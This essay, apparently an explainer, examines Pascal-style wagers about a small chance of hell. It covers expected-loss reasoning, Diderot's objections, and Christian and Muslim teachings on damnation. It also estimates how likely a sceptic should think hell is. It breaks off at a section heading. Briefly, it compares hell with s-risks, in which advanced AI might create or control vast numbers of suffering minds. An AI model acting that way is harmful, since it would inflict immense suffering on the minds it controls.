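# When a small chance of hell should move us to act: Pascal-style reasoning, rival religions and AI-driven suffering

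## What is the argument from a small chance of hell?

The argument from a small chance of hell is that people who think hell probably does not exist still have reason to do something about it, because the loss would be so large if they were wrong. The argument is a wager, in which a person chooses what to believe or do for the expected outcome, rather than because the evidence shows the belief is true. It descends from the best-known wager in philosophy, the bet on God that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) sketched in his *Pensées*, a collection of notes he never finished.

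### Credence and expected loss

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Fire insurance shows how the two combine. Suppose a homeowner's credence in a serious fire this year is 1 in 500, and a fire would cost her £300,000. Without insurance, her expected loss is £600. A policy that covers all the damage costs £400, so it is the better choice even though she thinks a fire is very unlikely.

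Real insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, but people sensibly buy from them anyway, because losing a home all at once hurts far more than losing the same sum in small instalments. The losses in the calculation should therefore measure how bad an outcome is for the person, and money is only a rough substitute for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* states the rule in terms of gains. For each act, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. Minimising expected loss is the same rule with the signs reversed.

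### What Pascal wrote

Pascal's wager appears in note 233, under the heading "Infinite—nothing". Pascal argues that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone must choose, because living one way or another is already a choice. He therefore compares the outcomes: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing."

Pascal imagines an opponent who objects that he may be staking too much, and answers by comparing the stake with the expected winnings. Suppose the odds are even and the stake is one life. A prize of two lives makes the bet fair, since half of two is one. A prize of three makes it favourable, since half of three is one and a half, and a player who has to play would be foolish to turn it down. In the wager itself, the prize is "an infinity of an infinitely happy life" and the stake is finite, so the bet is worth taking at any chance of winning that is not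 infinitely small. Infinite quantities bring difficulties of their own, which a version with finite numbers avoids.

All of this concerns a gain, and the passage never uses the word "hell". Pascal comes closest when he says that human nature has "error and misery" to shun, and that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect. Scholars disagree about how bad the misery is supposed to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Hacking took it to mean damnation and Michael Martin gave it a value of negative infinity, while Jordan Howard Sobel kept it finite, a reading that the line about the outcast supports. Pascal's conclusion follows on any of these readings, because the infinite gain is enough to decide the comparison by itself.

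Pascal discusses hell more directly in the notes around the wager. In *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, he writes that only life lies between us and heaven or hell, and he describes people who never look into religion as "in peril of eternal woe". One short note comes close to the hell argument itself. An objector says that believers' hope of salvation comes with a fear of hell. Pascal replies by asking who has more reason to fear hell: someone who does not know whether it exists and is certain of damnation if it does, or someone who believes in it and hopes for salvation. He also had a scruple about arguing this way, writing that to put religion into people by force and threats is to put terror there instead. That may be why the wager itself dwells on happiness, though this is a guess.

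Later retellings of Pascal's wager add hell as a possible outcome. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a version in which God punishes the non-Christian with "an eternity in the fires of Hell". Adding hell makes the argument harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone is indifferent to torment. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Swinburne observed that the prospect of salvation appeals more to some people than to others.

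### The argument with hell put in

Take a person who doubts that hell exists and is considering some particular step that might keep her out of it. The argument then has four premises:

1. Her credence that hell exists, and that she will go there unless she takes the step, is greater than zero.
2. Going there would be an enormous loss.
3. The step would keep her out, and its cost is modest.
4. She ought to choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

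The conclusion is that she ought to take the step as long as her credence *p* multiplied by the loss *L* exceeds the cost *c* (*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*). Popular statements of the argument tend to omit this condition. When the loss is finite, her credence must exceed *c*/*L*, not just zero, and this threshold falls as the loss grows.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one unit of loss is one thoroughly miserable day. Suppose also that the step leads to a loss of 1,000 units over a lifetime, equivalent to nearly three years of misery but spread over decades of observance and forgone pleasures. Finally, suppose that hell lasts a billion miserable days, or about 2.7 million years, which is very short compared with an eternal hell.

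| | Hell exists | Hell does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Take the step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do not take the step | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

If her credence is 1 in 1,000, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000,000 units, compared with 1,000 for taking the step. At 1 in a million, the expected losses are equal. At 1 in 10 million, doing nothing has an expected loss of only 100 units, so she should do nothing.

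A doubter can resist the argument at several points. If someone's credence in hell is exactly zero, multiplying it by the badness of hell still gives zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a strict atheist may defend a credence of zero, for instance by arguing that the idea of God is contradictory. Premise 3 combines two claims, that the step works and that it requires little sacrifice, and either could be false. If the step has only an even chance of working, the threshold in the example doubles to 2 in a million.

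Pascal thought that taking the step would make the convert better off even in this life. The convert would become honest, humble and grateful, and would give up only "poisonous pleasures". If he was right, taking the step is better in both columns of the table and the credence no longer matters. But a person who would have to leave a marriage or a career for a faith she thinks false will think she has much more to lose.

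Premise 4 seems reasonable for fire insurance, but much less so when the credence is tiny. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which it seems you must pay a mugger because he makes a wildly improbable threat of vast but finite harm.

### One's own damnation and other people's

So far the argument has been self-regarding, meaning that the person choosing is also the person at risk. In the altruistic version, the loss to avoid is the damnation of others.

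In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, the philosopher Eric Sampson addresses the altruistic version of the argument to effective altruists, people who try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good. It is aimed especially at longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and worry about catastrophes that could ruin it. Sampson adds another possible catastrophe, that trillions of people or more will go to hell forever because they rejected the one true God or religion. He suggests spending resources to prevent this, for example by funding missionaries, with the most money going to the most probable religion.

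The calculation changes in two ways. The loss grows with the number of people at risk, but a donor has far less control over a stranger's fate than over her own conduct, so she also has to multiply the loss by the chance that her money makes a difference. Suppose her credence in hell is 1 in 1,000, a donation costs her 1,000 units, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of keeping one person out of the hell in the table. The donation then prevents an expected loss of 10,000 units, so it is worth making. If the chance of helping anyone is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss prevented drops to 100 units, and the donation is not worth making.

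The altruistic version of the wager is driven by worry about one's neighbours, so it avoids the complaint that seeking God for a reward is greedy, as well as Voltaire's that the wager is "a bit indecent and childish". But it invites a nastier objection. In *Thoughts on Religion* (1770), the French philosopher Denis Diderot imagines a Catholic father who is convinced that his child will probably fail to live up to the Gospels and be lost. Diderot concludes, with heavy irony, that the kindest thing the father can do is kill the child at birth and so assure it of heaven. He asks why a man may inoculate his son against smallpox but may not kill him to protect him from hell.

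Diderot was mocking Christian doctrine, not discussing wagers, but his satire also weakens premise 4. When one possible loss is far larger than all the others, a rule that counts only expected loss will permit almost any means of preventing it. Counting the father's own damnation for murder doesn't change the result, because losing one father is a smaller loss than losing several children. Anyone who relies on the altruistic version therefore needs a limit on permissible means that doesn't come from the calculation itself.

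### Believing and acting

A person can wager by believing, or trying to become convinced that a religion is true, and by acting, or doing something that might avert the loss whatever she believes. Pascal combines the two by treating action as a means to belief. His doubter accepts the reasoning but complains that he is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to copy people who were once in his position, by taking holy water and having masses said, and predicts that belief will follow.

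Sampson asks us only to act, not to believe anything, so he can set aside the standard objections that people cannot believe at will, that believing for a reward is wrong, and that God would not accept such belief.

Another way to act on a small chance of hell is to look into a religion. This takes little time or effort, and a person without any faith can do it honestly. Pascal compares people who are indifferent to the question to a prisoner who has one hour to find out whether he has been condemned. An hour is enough to get the sentence repealed, but he spends it playing cards.

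It is less clear whether acting without belief keeps anyone out of hell, because that depends on what sends people there. If God damns people for lack of faith, then taking holy water without faith does not reduce the expected loss, and premise 3 is false for that step.

### The imam and the AI

None of the four premises is specific to Christianity. Diderot raised this problem for Pascal in a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." An imam, who leads prayer in a mosque, can point to a Muslim hell, a non-zero credence in it and the modest sacrifice needed to avoid it, and conclude that the doubter should turn to Islam. In fact, the encyclopedia lists al-Ghazali, a Muslim theologian who died in 1111, among the possible precursors of Pascal's reasoning.

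Pascal knew that unbelievers compared "Turks", as he called Muslims, with Christians and pointed to prophets and saints on both sides. He answered that a person who cares about the truth must "look at it in detail". This is reasonable advice, but following it means weighing evidence, which the wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

Diderot's remark has grown into the many-gods objection, which is that the wager leaves out rival gods who would reward and punish differently. The objection applies most directly to someone who is neither Christian nor Muslim. By becoming a Christian, she may lower her chance of going to a Christian hell but raise her chance of going to a Muslim one. If the reasons for and against converting are equally strong, they cancel, and the two hells together give her no net reason to convert. Diderot's remark alone doesn't show that they are equally strong, because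 two arguments can have the same form but different weight. Their weight depends on how probable each hell is and on who would go there according to each religion.

People also make this form of argument without invoking a god, as with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth. Some fear that advanced AI could cause such suffering, for example by creating or controlling enormous numbers of minds that can suffer.

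An s-risk resembles hell in that its probability is disputed, the loss would be immense, and working against it now takes little effort and money by comparison. Sampson argues that longtermists cannot consistently fund work against catastrophes such as "killer AI" while ignoring hell, unless the expected value of that work is higher. His examples mostly concern human extinction, but an s-risk is a closer match for hell because in both cases the aim is to prevent suffering. Someone who gives money to avert one and dismisses the other needs to explain the relevant difference.

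## Who goes to hell according to Christian and Muslim doctrine, and for how long?

Most Christian churches and most Sunni scholars have taught that some people suffer in hell forever. But Christians disagree among themselves about who those people are, as do Muslims, and a minority in each religion believes that the suffering ends. Whether the risk of the Christian hell offsets the risk of the Muslim one depends on who would go to each.

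### How long the Christian hell lasts

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig divided the traditional Christian doctrine of hell into four claims: the people in hell go on existing, at least some people go there, nobody there can ever leave, and hell's purpose is to punish people for the lives they led (Harris 2025, *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell* calls this the primary doctrine throughout Christian history, with one small modification. Some Christians have believed that Jesus preached in hell between his death and his resurrection, and that some of the dead accepted his message and left.

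The main text for the traditional view is Matthew 25, where Jesus describes the last judgment. He sends the wicked to "eternal punishment" and the righteous to "eternal life". Traditionalists argue that "eternal" must mean the same thing both times, so hell lasts as long as heaven does. They also cite Mark 9, where Jesus warns of a hell where the worm never dies and the fire never goes out.

Annihilationists think that the damned eventually cease to exist. They point to John 3:16, which contrasts eternal life with perishing, and to the "everlasting destruction" of 2 Thessalonians 1:9. They take the "eternal punishment" of Matthew 25 to mean an irreversible one, just as an execution is brief but permanent. They also note that the worm and the fire come from Isaiah 66:24, where they consume dead bodies. In *No Exit*, Jacoby (2013) describes this view as punishment followed by annihilation,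 so the damned could still suffer for a long time first.

Universalists cite Colossians 1:20, which says God was pleased to reconcile all things to himself through Christ. They argue that the Greek adjective in Matthew 25, *aiōnios*, can mean "belonging to the age to come" rather than "endless". Many still believe in hell but think people leave it once it has reformed them.

The traditional view has much more official support. Jacoby calls infinite torment the official position of most churches, which carries weight because his text appears on Rethinking Hell, a website that promotes annihilationism. He adds that all three views existed in ancient Judaism and the early Church, so neither alternative is modern. Harris finds little support for annihilationism in scripture or tradition. The parallel in Matthew 25 favours the traditional view, but not decisively, because permanent death would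 also parallel permanent life.

Christians who believe in an eternal hell have different views of its suffering. In the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, the chief punishment is eternal separation from God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a free will view, on which hell exists to respect the choice of people who do not want to be with God. Some Catholics accept that hell is eternal but hope that nobody is in it. Staples (2025), in *What Is Hell?*, attributes this view to the theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar and Bishop Robert Barron, and rejects it.

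### Whom the Christian hell threatens

In the judgment scene in Matthew 25, Jesus condemns people who failed to feed the hungry, take in strangers or look after the sick. The scene does not mention belief, so a generous Muslim or atheist might pass this test, while a stingy Christian would fail it. In Mark 16:16, however, Jesus says that those who believe and are baptized will be saved and those who do not believe will be condemned, although the oldest manuscripts of Mark lack this verse.

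Exclusivists, who hold that only Christians escape hell, rely on verses of the second kind and on John 14:6, where Jesus says that no one comes to the Father except through him. The strictest exclusivists believe that even people who have never heard of Jesus go to hell. They argue from Romans 1:20 that the created world gives everyone enough evidence of God that no one has an excuse. On the exclusivist view, a devout Muslim and an agnostic both go to hell, since neither has faith in Christ.

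The Catholic Church, to which about half of all Christians belong, is inclusivist. The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) teaches that the Church is necessary for salvation, but that people who do not know the Gospel "through no fault of their own" can attain salvation if they sincerely seek God and, with the help of grace, follow their conscience. It says that God also helps people who blamelessly lack explicit knowledge of him and try to live well. It lists Muslims first among those who acknowledge the Creator and says that they "adore the one and merciful God". None of this guarantees anyone heaven, and the same passage warns that some who live and die without God are "exposed to final despair".

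The Second Vatican Council taught that anyone who knows that Christ made the Catholic Church necessary, and still refuses to enter it or remain in it, "could not be saved". A sceptic who has read the Gospels and found them unconvincing does not obviously know this. Her salvation depends on whether her unbelief is blameless, and the Council gave no test for that.

Blameless ignorance does not excuse everything else a person does. According to the Catechism of the Catholic Church, God predestines nobody to hell, and a person goes there only by wilfully turning away from him and persisting to the end. But people can turn away without having God in mind. In *Hell?*, Rooney (2024) argues that someone who commits a serious sin has preferred something else to God, just as someone who chooses water has not chosen milk, even if milk never crossed her mind. Rooney is also sympathetic to the view that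 non-Christians can come to saving faith without describing God correctly. If both points are right, an uncommitted person's conduct may matter more than her beliefs about the Trinity.

Christians who follow Augustine would add that nobody can earn rescue from hell. On the view Harris draws from him, no human action, belief or decision merits God's grace, and God can give it in a way that guarantees its acceptance. A calculated step towards Christianity would then not by itself save anyone from hell, though it might be a sign that God had already given them grace.

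In Catholic teaching, anyone who dies in a state of mortal sin goes to hell, including baptised believers. According to the Catechism, believers who die in God's friendship but are still imperfect undergo purification after death and are then certain to enter heaven.

Knowledge can also make the punishment worse. In Luke 12:47-48, Jesus says that a servant who knew his master's will and ignored it will receive many blows, while one who did not know it will receive few. The Second Vatican Council similarly warned that Catholics who fail to respond to grace will be "the more severely judged". This principle suggests that someone who understands Christianity and rejects it risks more than someone who has never heard of it.

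### Believers and unbelievers in the Muslim Fire

Nearly nine in ten Muslims are Sunni. The dominant Sunni doctrine is that believers in one God go to Paradise, some after a period in the Fire for their sins, and that unbelievers stay in the Fire for ever (Hoover 2015, *A Muslim Conflict over Universal Salvation*).

The Qur'an contains many warnings to unbelievers. According to 2:24, a fire fueled by people and stones awaits them. In 4:56, God says that whenever the fire burns through their skins, he will give them new ones so that they go on tasting the punishment. According to 33:64-65, they will remain in the flames forever.

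In Muslim doctrine, a Muslim who dies with grave sins but some faith eventually leaves hell. In a hadith, a report of what Muhammad said or did, God orders the angels to take out of the Fire anyone with even a mustard seed's weight of faith. Brown (2018) relates in *The Fate of Non-Muslims* that these people come out burnt like coals and grow again in the River of Life. This resembles the Catholic purification after death but extends to graver sinners, since Catholic doctrine holds that anyone who dies in mortal sin never leaves hell.

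The gravest sin in Islam is *shirk*, or associating others with God. Qur'an 4:48 says that God does not forgive it, although he may forgive anything less. Brown reads this verse together with 39:53, in which God forgives all sins, and concludes that God must at least forgive people who repent of shirk. Christians are at particular risk because they worship Jesus as God. Qur'an 5:72 calls this unbelief and warns that God has forbidden Paradise to anyone who associates others with him. An agnostic who worships nobody does not commit shirk in this obvious way, but mainstream Sunnis still count her as an unbeliever.

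### The disputed standing of Christians and Jews

Other verses are more favourable to Christians and Jews. Qur'an 2:62 promises a reward to Jews, Christians and Sabians (another ancient religious community) if they believe in God and the Last Day and do good. According to 3:85, however, God will accept no religion other than Islam.

Brown reports that for fourteen centuries almost all Muslim scholars have held that only Islam leads to salvation. Some took Quran 2:62 to cover only those Jews and Christians who also accepted Muhammad's message. Others thought that later verses had replaced (abrogated) it. Scholars did not openly defend the more generous reading until the twentieth century. The Pakistani scholar Fazlur Rahman concluded from 2:62 that God saves anyone, from any community, who believes in him and the Last Day and does good deeds. Some who agree with him take the word *islam* in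 verses such as 3:85 to mean submission to God in general.

Brown objects that the general meaning is hard to defend because a similar verse, 3:19, leads straight into criticism of Jews and Christians for ignoring Muhammad's message. His point about the context is strong, and tradition is overwhelmingly exclusivist. Rahman's reading also does little for an atheist, because it makes belief in God a condition of salvation. It improves the prospects of a committed Christian, or of someone who believes in God without joining a religion, far more than an atheist's.

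### People whom the message never reached

Exclusivist Muslims still make an exception for people who have never had a fair chance to accept Islam. The main text is Qur'an 17:15, in which God says he does not punish people before sending them a messenger. The Maturidi school of Sunni theology limits the exception. According to Brown, its theologians expect even someone alone on a desert island to work out that there is a Creator. Among people who have never heard of Islam, a Christian would at least meet this requirement, but an atheist would not.

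Al-Ghazali, the theologian whose reasoning may have anticipated Pascal's, asked what counts as hearing the message. SeekersGuidance's *Is Imam al-Ghazali’s View on the Excused Ignorant Valid?* quotes his hope that God's mercy includes most of the Christians of his time, because they lived in distant lands. He excused those who had never heard Muhammad's name, but considered those who knew of his character and miracles and still denied him to be unbelievers. A translation hosted by the Dominican House of Studies describes these unbelievers as people who lived beside Muslim territory or among Muslims.

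Al-Ghazali also excused the third group, who had heard only bad things about Muhammad. According to *Marco Demichelis on Mohammad Hassan Khalil’s Islam and the Fate of Others*, a review of two books on the subject, he excused people who encountered the true message and were moved to investigate it as well. An uncommitted person who is seriously looking into Islam may therefore be safer than one who has understood it and lost interest.

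Some modern scholars go further. Brown asks about an American in rural Nebraska who has only heard of Islam in connection with terrorism and the oppression of women. The Yemeni scholar Muqbil al-Wadi'i thought that the people of the United States and Europe counted as unreached. Rashid Rida, an Egyptian reformer, held that people have not really heard the message until it reaches them in an attractive and compelling form. By that standard, many people who know a fair amount about Islam still count as unreached.

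### Whether the Fire ends

The best-known challenge to an eternal Fire came from the Damascus theologian Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328, and his pupil Ibn al-Qayyim. This is surprising because both have a reputation for strictness. *Islamic Universalism* (Hoover, 2009) traces their position to a treatise that Ibn Taymiyya wrote in prison shortly before his death.

Ibn Taymiyya began with a saying of Umar, one of Muhammad's companions. According to Umar, even if the people of the Fire stayed there as long as the sand of Alij, a desert tract on the way to Mecca, a day would come when they left. Ibn Taymiyya used this saying to interpret Qur'an 78:23, where the inhabitants of the Fire stay for "long stretches of time", and argued that the verse includes unbelievers. He also cited 11:107, where they remain as long as the heavens and the earth endure, "except as your Lord wills". Other verses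 state that unbelievers stay in the Fire for ever, which he took to mean for as long as the punishment lasts.

His other arguments were about God's character. He held that God's mercy overcomes his anger, and that God punishes people to cleanse them, which endless punishment could not do. Ibn al-Qayyim developed this idea and called the Fire "the Great Remedy". In one work he added that God's justice rules out endless punishment for unbelief that lasted only a lifetime.

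Their opponents replied that Muslim scholars had already settled the matter by consensus. According to Hoover, the classical doctrine rests mainly on this consensus, though its defenders also quote the Qur'an. Ibn Taymiyya accepted only the consensus of the earliest Muslim generations as binding, and denied that they had agreed about the Fire. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether later scholars can settle a question that earlier ones left open.

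In 1348, the Damascus judge al-Subki wrote a refutation that called it unbelief to deny that the Fire is eternal. Ibn al-Qayyim seems to have backed down, since he wrote in his last book that fire cannot cleanse a person who associates others with God, any more than the sea can cleanse a dog. Hoover thinks that al-Subki prevailed more through his influence than through his reasoning, because he never answered the arguments about God's mercy and purpose. The view that the Fire will end has kept some distinguished supporters, including the influential scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who endorsed Ibn al-Qayyim's arguments in 2002 and 2003.

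Even a Fire that ends could mean a vast loss. If each grain of Alij's sand stood for one day, the billion days in the earlier example would be only about a bathtub of sand.

### Hypocrites and lighter punishments

Muslims also recognise degrees of punishment. Al-Ghazali wrote that people's pain and pleasure in the afterlife vary in innumerable ways. According to Brown, the scholar Ibn Hajar cited the case of Muhammad's uncle Abu Talib to show that good deeds can reduce even an unbeliever's punishment.

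Qur'an 4:145 places the hypocrites in the lowest depth of the Fire. These were people in Medina who professed Islam while secretly disbelieving it, and the next verse exempts those who repent. Someone who tries to avoid the Muslim hell by conduct alone could therefore end up worse off than an honest doubter, because she would practice Islam outwardly without believing it. But the hypocrites were accused of deceit, so the verse does not clearly apply to someone who tries out Muslim prayer and is open about her uncertainty.

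### Who faces which fate

In the table, strict Christianity means exclusivism with eternal torment, and lenient Christianity means the inclusivism of the Second Vatican Council. Strict Islam is the mainstream Sunni doctrine, and lenient Islam combines Rahman's reading of Quran 2:62 with Rida's standard for hearing the message. The table omits universalism and Ibn Taymiyya's position because on both views everyone eventually leaves hell.

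In the table, the committed Christian and the committed Muslim have each heard the other religion's message accurately. "Better off" and "worse off" compare a rival religion's adherent with an uncommitted person who has heard the same message. Under strict Islam, the Christian's rating is uncertain. She and the uncommitted person both face an eternal Fire, and shirk may bring her a heavier punishment, but Quran 5:72 does not compare her punishment with that of someone who denies God altogether.

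| | Strict Christianity | Lenient Christianity | Strict Islam | Lenient Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed Christian | Heaven, if her faith is genuine | Heaven, unless she dies in mortal sin | Hell for ever. Rival: same duration, possibly worse punishment | Heaven possible through belief in God and good deeds. Rival: better than an atheist, same as an unaffiliated believer in God |
| Committed Muslim | Hell for ever. Rival: same | Heaven possible. Rival: somewhat better, especially than an atheist | Heaven, perhaps after a time in the Fire | Heaven, perhaps after a time in the Fire |
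| Uncommitted person who has heard the message | Hell for ever | Heaven possible if her unbelief is blameless | Hell for ever, though al-Ghazali excuses an active investigator | Heaven possible if she believes in God and does good; no such promise for an atheist |
| Uncommitted person who has not heard the message | Hell for ever, with a lighter punishment | Heaven possible if she follows her conscience with God's help | No punishment for failing to follow Islam, but the Maturidi school expects belief in a Creator | God judges her by what she knew to be true and good |

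## How likely should a sceptic think hell is?

Few people have a ready estimate of how likely a particular religion's hell is to exist, but a sceptic can build one from three easier questions. How likely is it that God exists? If God exists, how likely is it that the religion is true? If the religion is true, how likely is it that everyone outside it goes to hell for ever? Multiplying the three answers gives her estimate.

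### Multiplying the factors

As an example with invented figures, suppose an uncommitted person has heard both the Christian and the Muslim message and thinks there is a 10% chance that God exists. If God does exist, she gives Christianity a 40% chance of being true and Islam 20%, which leaves 40% for everything else, such as Judaism or a creator who never revealed anything. She also thinks that if either Christianity or Islam is true, there is a 50% chance that all outsiders are damned for ever.

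Her credence in an exclusivist Christianity with an eternal hell is then 10% × 40% × 50% = 2%. For the Islamic equivalent it is 10% × 20% × 50% = 1%. The two religions cannot both be true, so she can add these to get a 3% chance of going to hell for ever simply because she belongs to neither. Her total risk is somewhat higher, since even an inclusivist God might damn her for a grave sin.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

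| | Exclusivist Christianity | Exclusivist Islam |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2% | 1% |
| God exists: 1% instead of 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| God exists: 50% instead of 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Christianity true if God exists: 10% instead of 40% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Christianity damns outsiders for ever if true: 5% instead of 50% | 0.2% | 1% |

If the sceptic changes her credence in God, both risks change in the same proportion, so the Christian hell stays twice as probable as the Muslim one. A change that affects only Christianity alters the ratio, and in the last two rows the Muslim hell becomes more probable.

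The figure for damnation is the probability of damnation if the religion is true. If Christianity were true, Jesus's words about eternal punishment and the agreement of most churches would deserve far more weight than a sceptic gives them now. The 1% she may want to enter because she finds eternal hell absurd is therefore probably too low.

Splitting a credence into factors can also make it too small. Seven conditions at 50% each multiply to less than 1%, and anyone who keeps adding conditions can reach a tiny number without weighing any evidence. If some conditions nearly follow from others, the true figure is much higher.

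### Arguments for God

Sampson thinks the probability of hell is far from negligible. He first cites the standard arguments for God. One, known as fine-tuning, is that the constants of physics lie in the narrow range that allows life, as they might if someone had chosen them. Another is that the universe might not have existed, so something that had to exist explains why it does.

If these arguments work, they raise the sceptic's credence in God. They do little for the other two factors, since a being who set the constants of physics might not care whether people are baptised. Only one argument on Sampson's list, the one from the resurrection of Jesus, clearly favours a particular religion. A commenter on Sampson's summary objects that there are philosophical arguments for God but none for hell. That goes slightly too far, because evidence for a religion is also evidence for what it teaches.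 But most of the arguments on the list don't change the chance of damnation given that a religion is true.

### Whether widespread belief is evidence

Sampson also points out that at least 57% of people belong to a religion with a heaven and a hell. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), Christians made up 28.8% of the world's population in 2020 and Muslims 25.6%. Together that is 54.4%, slightly below Sampson's figure. Not all Christians and Muslims believe in hell. According to National Geographic (2016), the share of Americans who believe in it fell from 71% to 58% in twenty years.

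When many people reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is good evidence, but people rarely form religious beliefs independently. Pew Research Center found that most people still identify with the religion of their childhood. It also found that the Muslim population grew mainly because Muslims are young on average and have many children, and growth of this kind doesn't make a religion more likely to be true.

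People who change religion have at least chosen for themselves, but their choices don't support Sampson's argument much either. Among adults under 55, about three people left Christianity for every one who joined, and most of those who left now have no religion. More people joined Islam than left it, but few did either.

No religion in Pew's count has a majority, so unless several can be true at once, most people are wrong about religion whatever the truth is. Sampson could reply that Christians and Muslims agree that God judges the dead. In a comment on Sampson's summary, Cody Fenwick argues that the Qur'an came after Christianity and drew on Christian sources, so it is not independent evidence.

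Fenwick also offers a debunking explanation, which accounts for a belief without assuming that it is true. He notes that people might invent a story like hell to control others. Widespread belief in hell is evidence for it only to the extent that more people would believe in hell if it existed than if it didn't. If fear of hell keeps members loyal and drives them to seek converts, the largest religions would probably teach it either way, so the fact that they do is little evidence that hell exists.

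A debunking explanation does not show that a belief is false. Parents may warn a child about a river mainly to keep her near the house, and the river may still be dangerous. Such an explanation removes a reason to raise our credence, but it gives no reason to lower it below what it would have been without the testimony.

Religious experience raises the same difficulty. Sampson notes that millions of people have reported experiences connected with Christianity or Islam. These experiences cannot all be accurate about which religion is true, and they are better evidence that something divine exists than that outsiders are damned.

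### The 6% of philosophers

Sampson bases his most precise figure on the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 18.83% accepted or leaned towards theism. He assumes, conservatively in his view, that a third of these theists believe in hell, and concludes that about 6% of "the most skeptical people on the planet" do.

Fenwick replies that a sceptical profession can include people who are not especially sceptical. The Dutch are very tall on average, but the shortest 6% of Dutch adults are not tall. Similarly, the philosophers who believe in hell may be no more sceptical than anyone else, while their colleagues raise the average.

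The 6% share of philosophers also has to be converted into a probability. One way is to average all the philosophers' credences. Suppose the believers are 80% sure of hell and the other 94% of philosophers give it 1 chance in 1,000. The average is then about 4.9%, close to Sampson's figure. But this method treats every philosopher as equally reliable on the subject, and the result is for hell in general, not specifically an exclusivist one.

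Perhaps specialists deserve more weight, since they know the arguments best. Sampson reports that 77.77% of the philosophers of religion in the survey were theists, and *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* gives 69.5%. But philosophers who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, describes critics' worry that the field is thinly veiled apologetics, in which philosophers defend conclusions they accepted in advance.

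Selection could also work in the other direction. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* suggests that religious students avoid philosophy because it seems hostile to them, which would make the profession as a whole more atheist than the arguments warrant. Because selection could bias the survey either way, it is weak evidence about God and even weaker evidence about hell. But it does show that informed people still take theism seriously, which counts against an extremely low credence in God.

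### Would a perfect God damn anyone for ever?

The main argument against an eternal hell is moral, and some Christians accept it. National Geographic reports that the evangelical theologian Clark Pinnock called everlasting torment "intolerable from a moral point of view". Harris sets out a version of the argument by the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams. An all-powerful God could keep everyone out of an eternal hell, an all-knowing God would know how, and a perfectly good God would want to. If God has all three qualities, nobody stays in hell for ever.

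The claim about what God would want is the weak point, since a good dentist sometimes causes pain. Harris therefore considers a more careful version, in which God prevents suffering unless he needs to permit it for a greater good or to avoid something at least as bad. The question is then whether eternal hell secures a good that God could not get any other way. Defenders of hell usually say this good is justice or freedom.

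Critics of the appeal to justice say that a finite life cannot deserve an infinite punishment. They add that God must draw a line somewhere between the saved and the damned, so two people of almost identical character will have infinitely different fates. Harris leaves both objections open because he thinks the appeal fails anyway. Christians believe that God saves people who do not deserve it. If this is not unjust, saving everyone would not be unjust either, so justice does not require God to leave anyone in hell.

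The appeal to freedom holds that God could save people who reject him only by overriding their wills. Harris answers with Augustine's view of grace, on which God can guarantee that a person freely accepts him. The universalist Thomas Talbott argues that anyone who rejected God while fully understanding what she was losing would be too irrational to count as free. He adds that a person without that understanding would be rejecting a caricature of God, and God could go on correcting her mistake.

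Rooney replies to Talbott that people can be responsible for a choice without grasping everything that is wrong with it. Someone who commits an assault often has little idea what it does to the victim, but not caring about the victim is part of the guilt and doesn't excuse the assault. On the classical Christian view that Rooney defends, a serious sin destroys the sinner's love of God. Only God can restore that love, so without God's help the sinner stays turned away from him forever.

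Rooney argues that Christians who hold this view have "Moorean" reasons to reject the arguments against hell. The name comes from G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had hands than of any sceptical argument that he didn't. Likewise, these Christians are more certain that people are guilty of serious sins than of any philosophical premise that implies otherwise.

A sceptic has no such certainty, so Rooney's reply gives her little reason to believe in hell. It still affects her calculation, because she has to estimate how likely it is that outsiders are damned if Christianity is true, and the classical view of sin is much more credible if Christianity is true. But Rooney is defending the possibility that people go to hell through their own fault, which does not establish exclusivism.

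In *Defending damnation* (2025), he also argues that universalists have to give up classical theism, the traditional philosophical account of God, on which God was free not to create anything. That is a serious loss for a Christian who wants to keep the theology of the early Church, but less of one for a sceptic.

Harris's own defence of hell is that God may have a reason for it that humans cannot see. If you see no elephant in an office, you can safely conclude that there isn't one, but you can't conclude the same about tardigrades, which are microscopic. Harris thinks our failure to see God's reason likewise doesn't show that there is none, especially since the New Testament says that much about the end of the world is hidden from us.

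Adams's work suggests an objection. She thinks God must be good to each person, not only to the world as a whole. If hell is so bad that the damned would have been better off never existing, no benefit to anyone else could make God good to them. A hidden benefit to the damned themselves couldn't either, because if it were large enough to do so, they would not have been better off never existing.

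Some philosophers describe a milder hell, in which even the damned have lives worth living overall. Harris doubts that this fits scripture, because Jesus said it would have been better for Judas never to have been born. A milder hell may be easier to believe in, but it is also a smaller loss, so the expected loss in the wager may not rise.

### How far the moral argument lowers the credence

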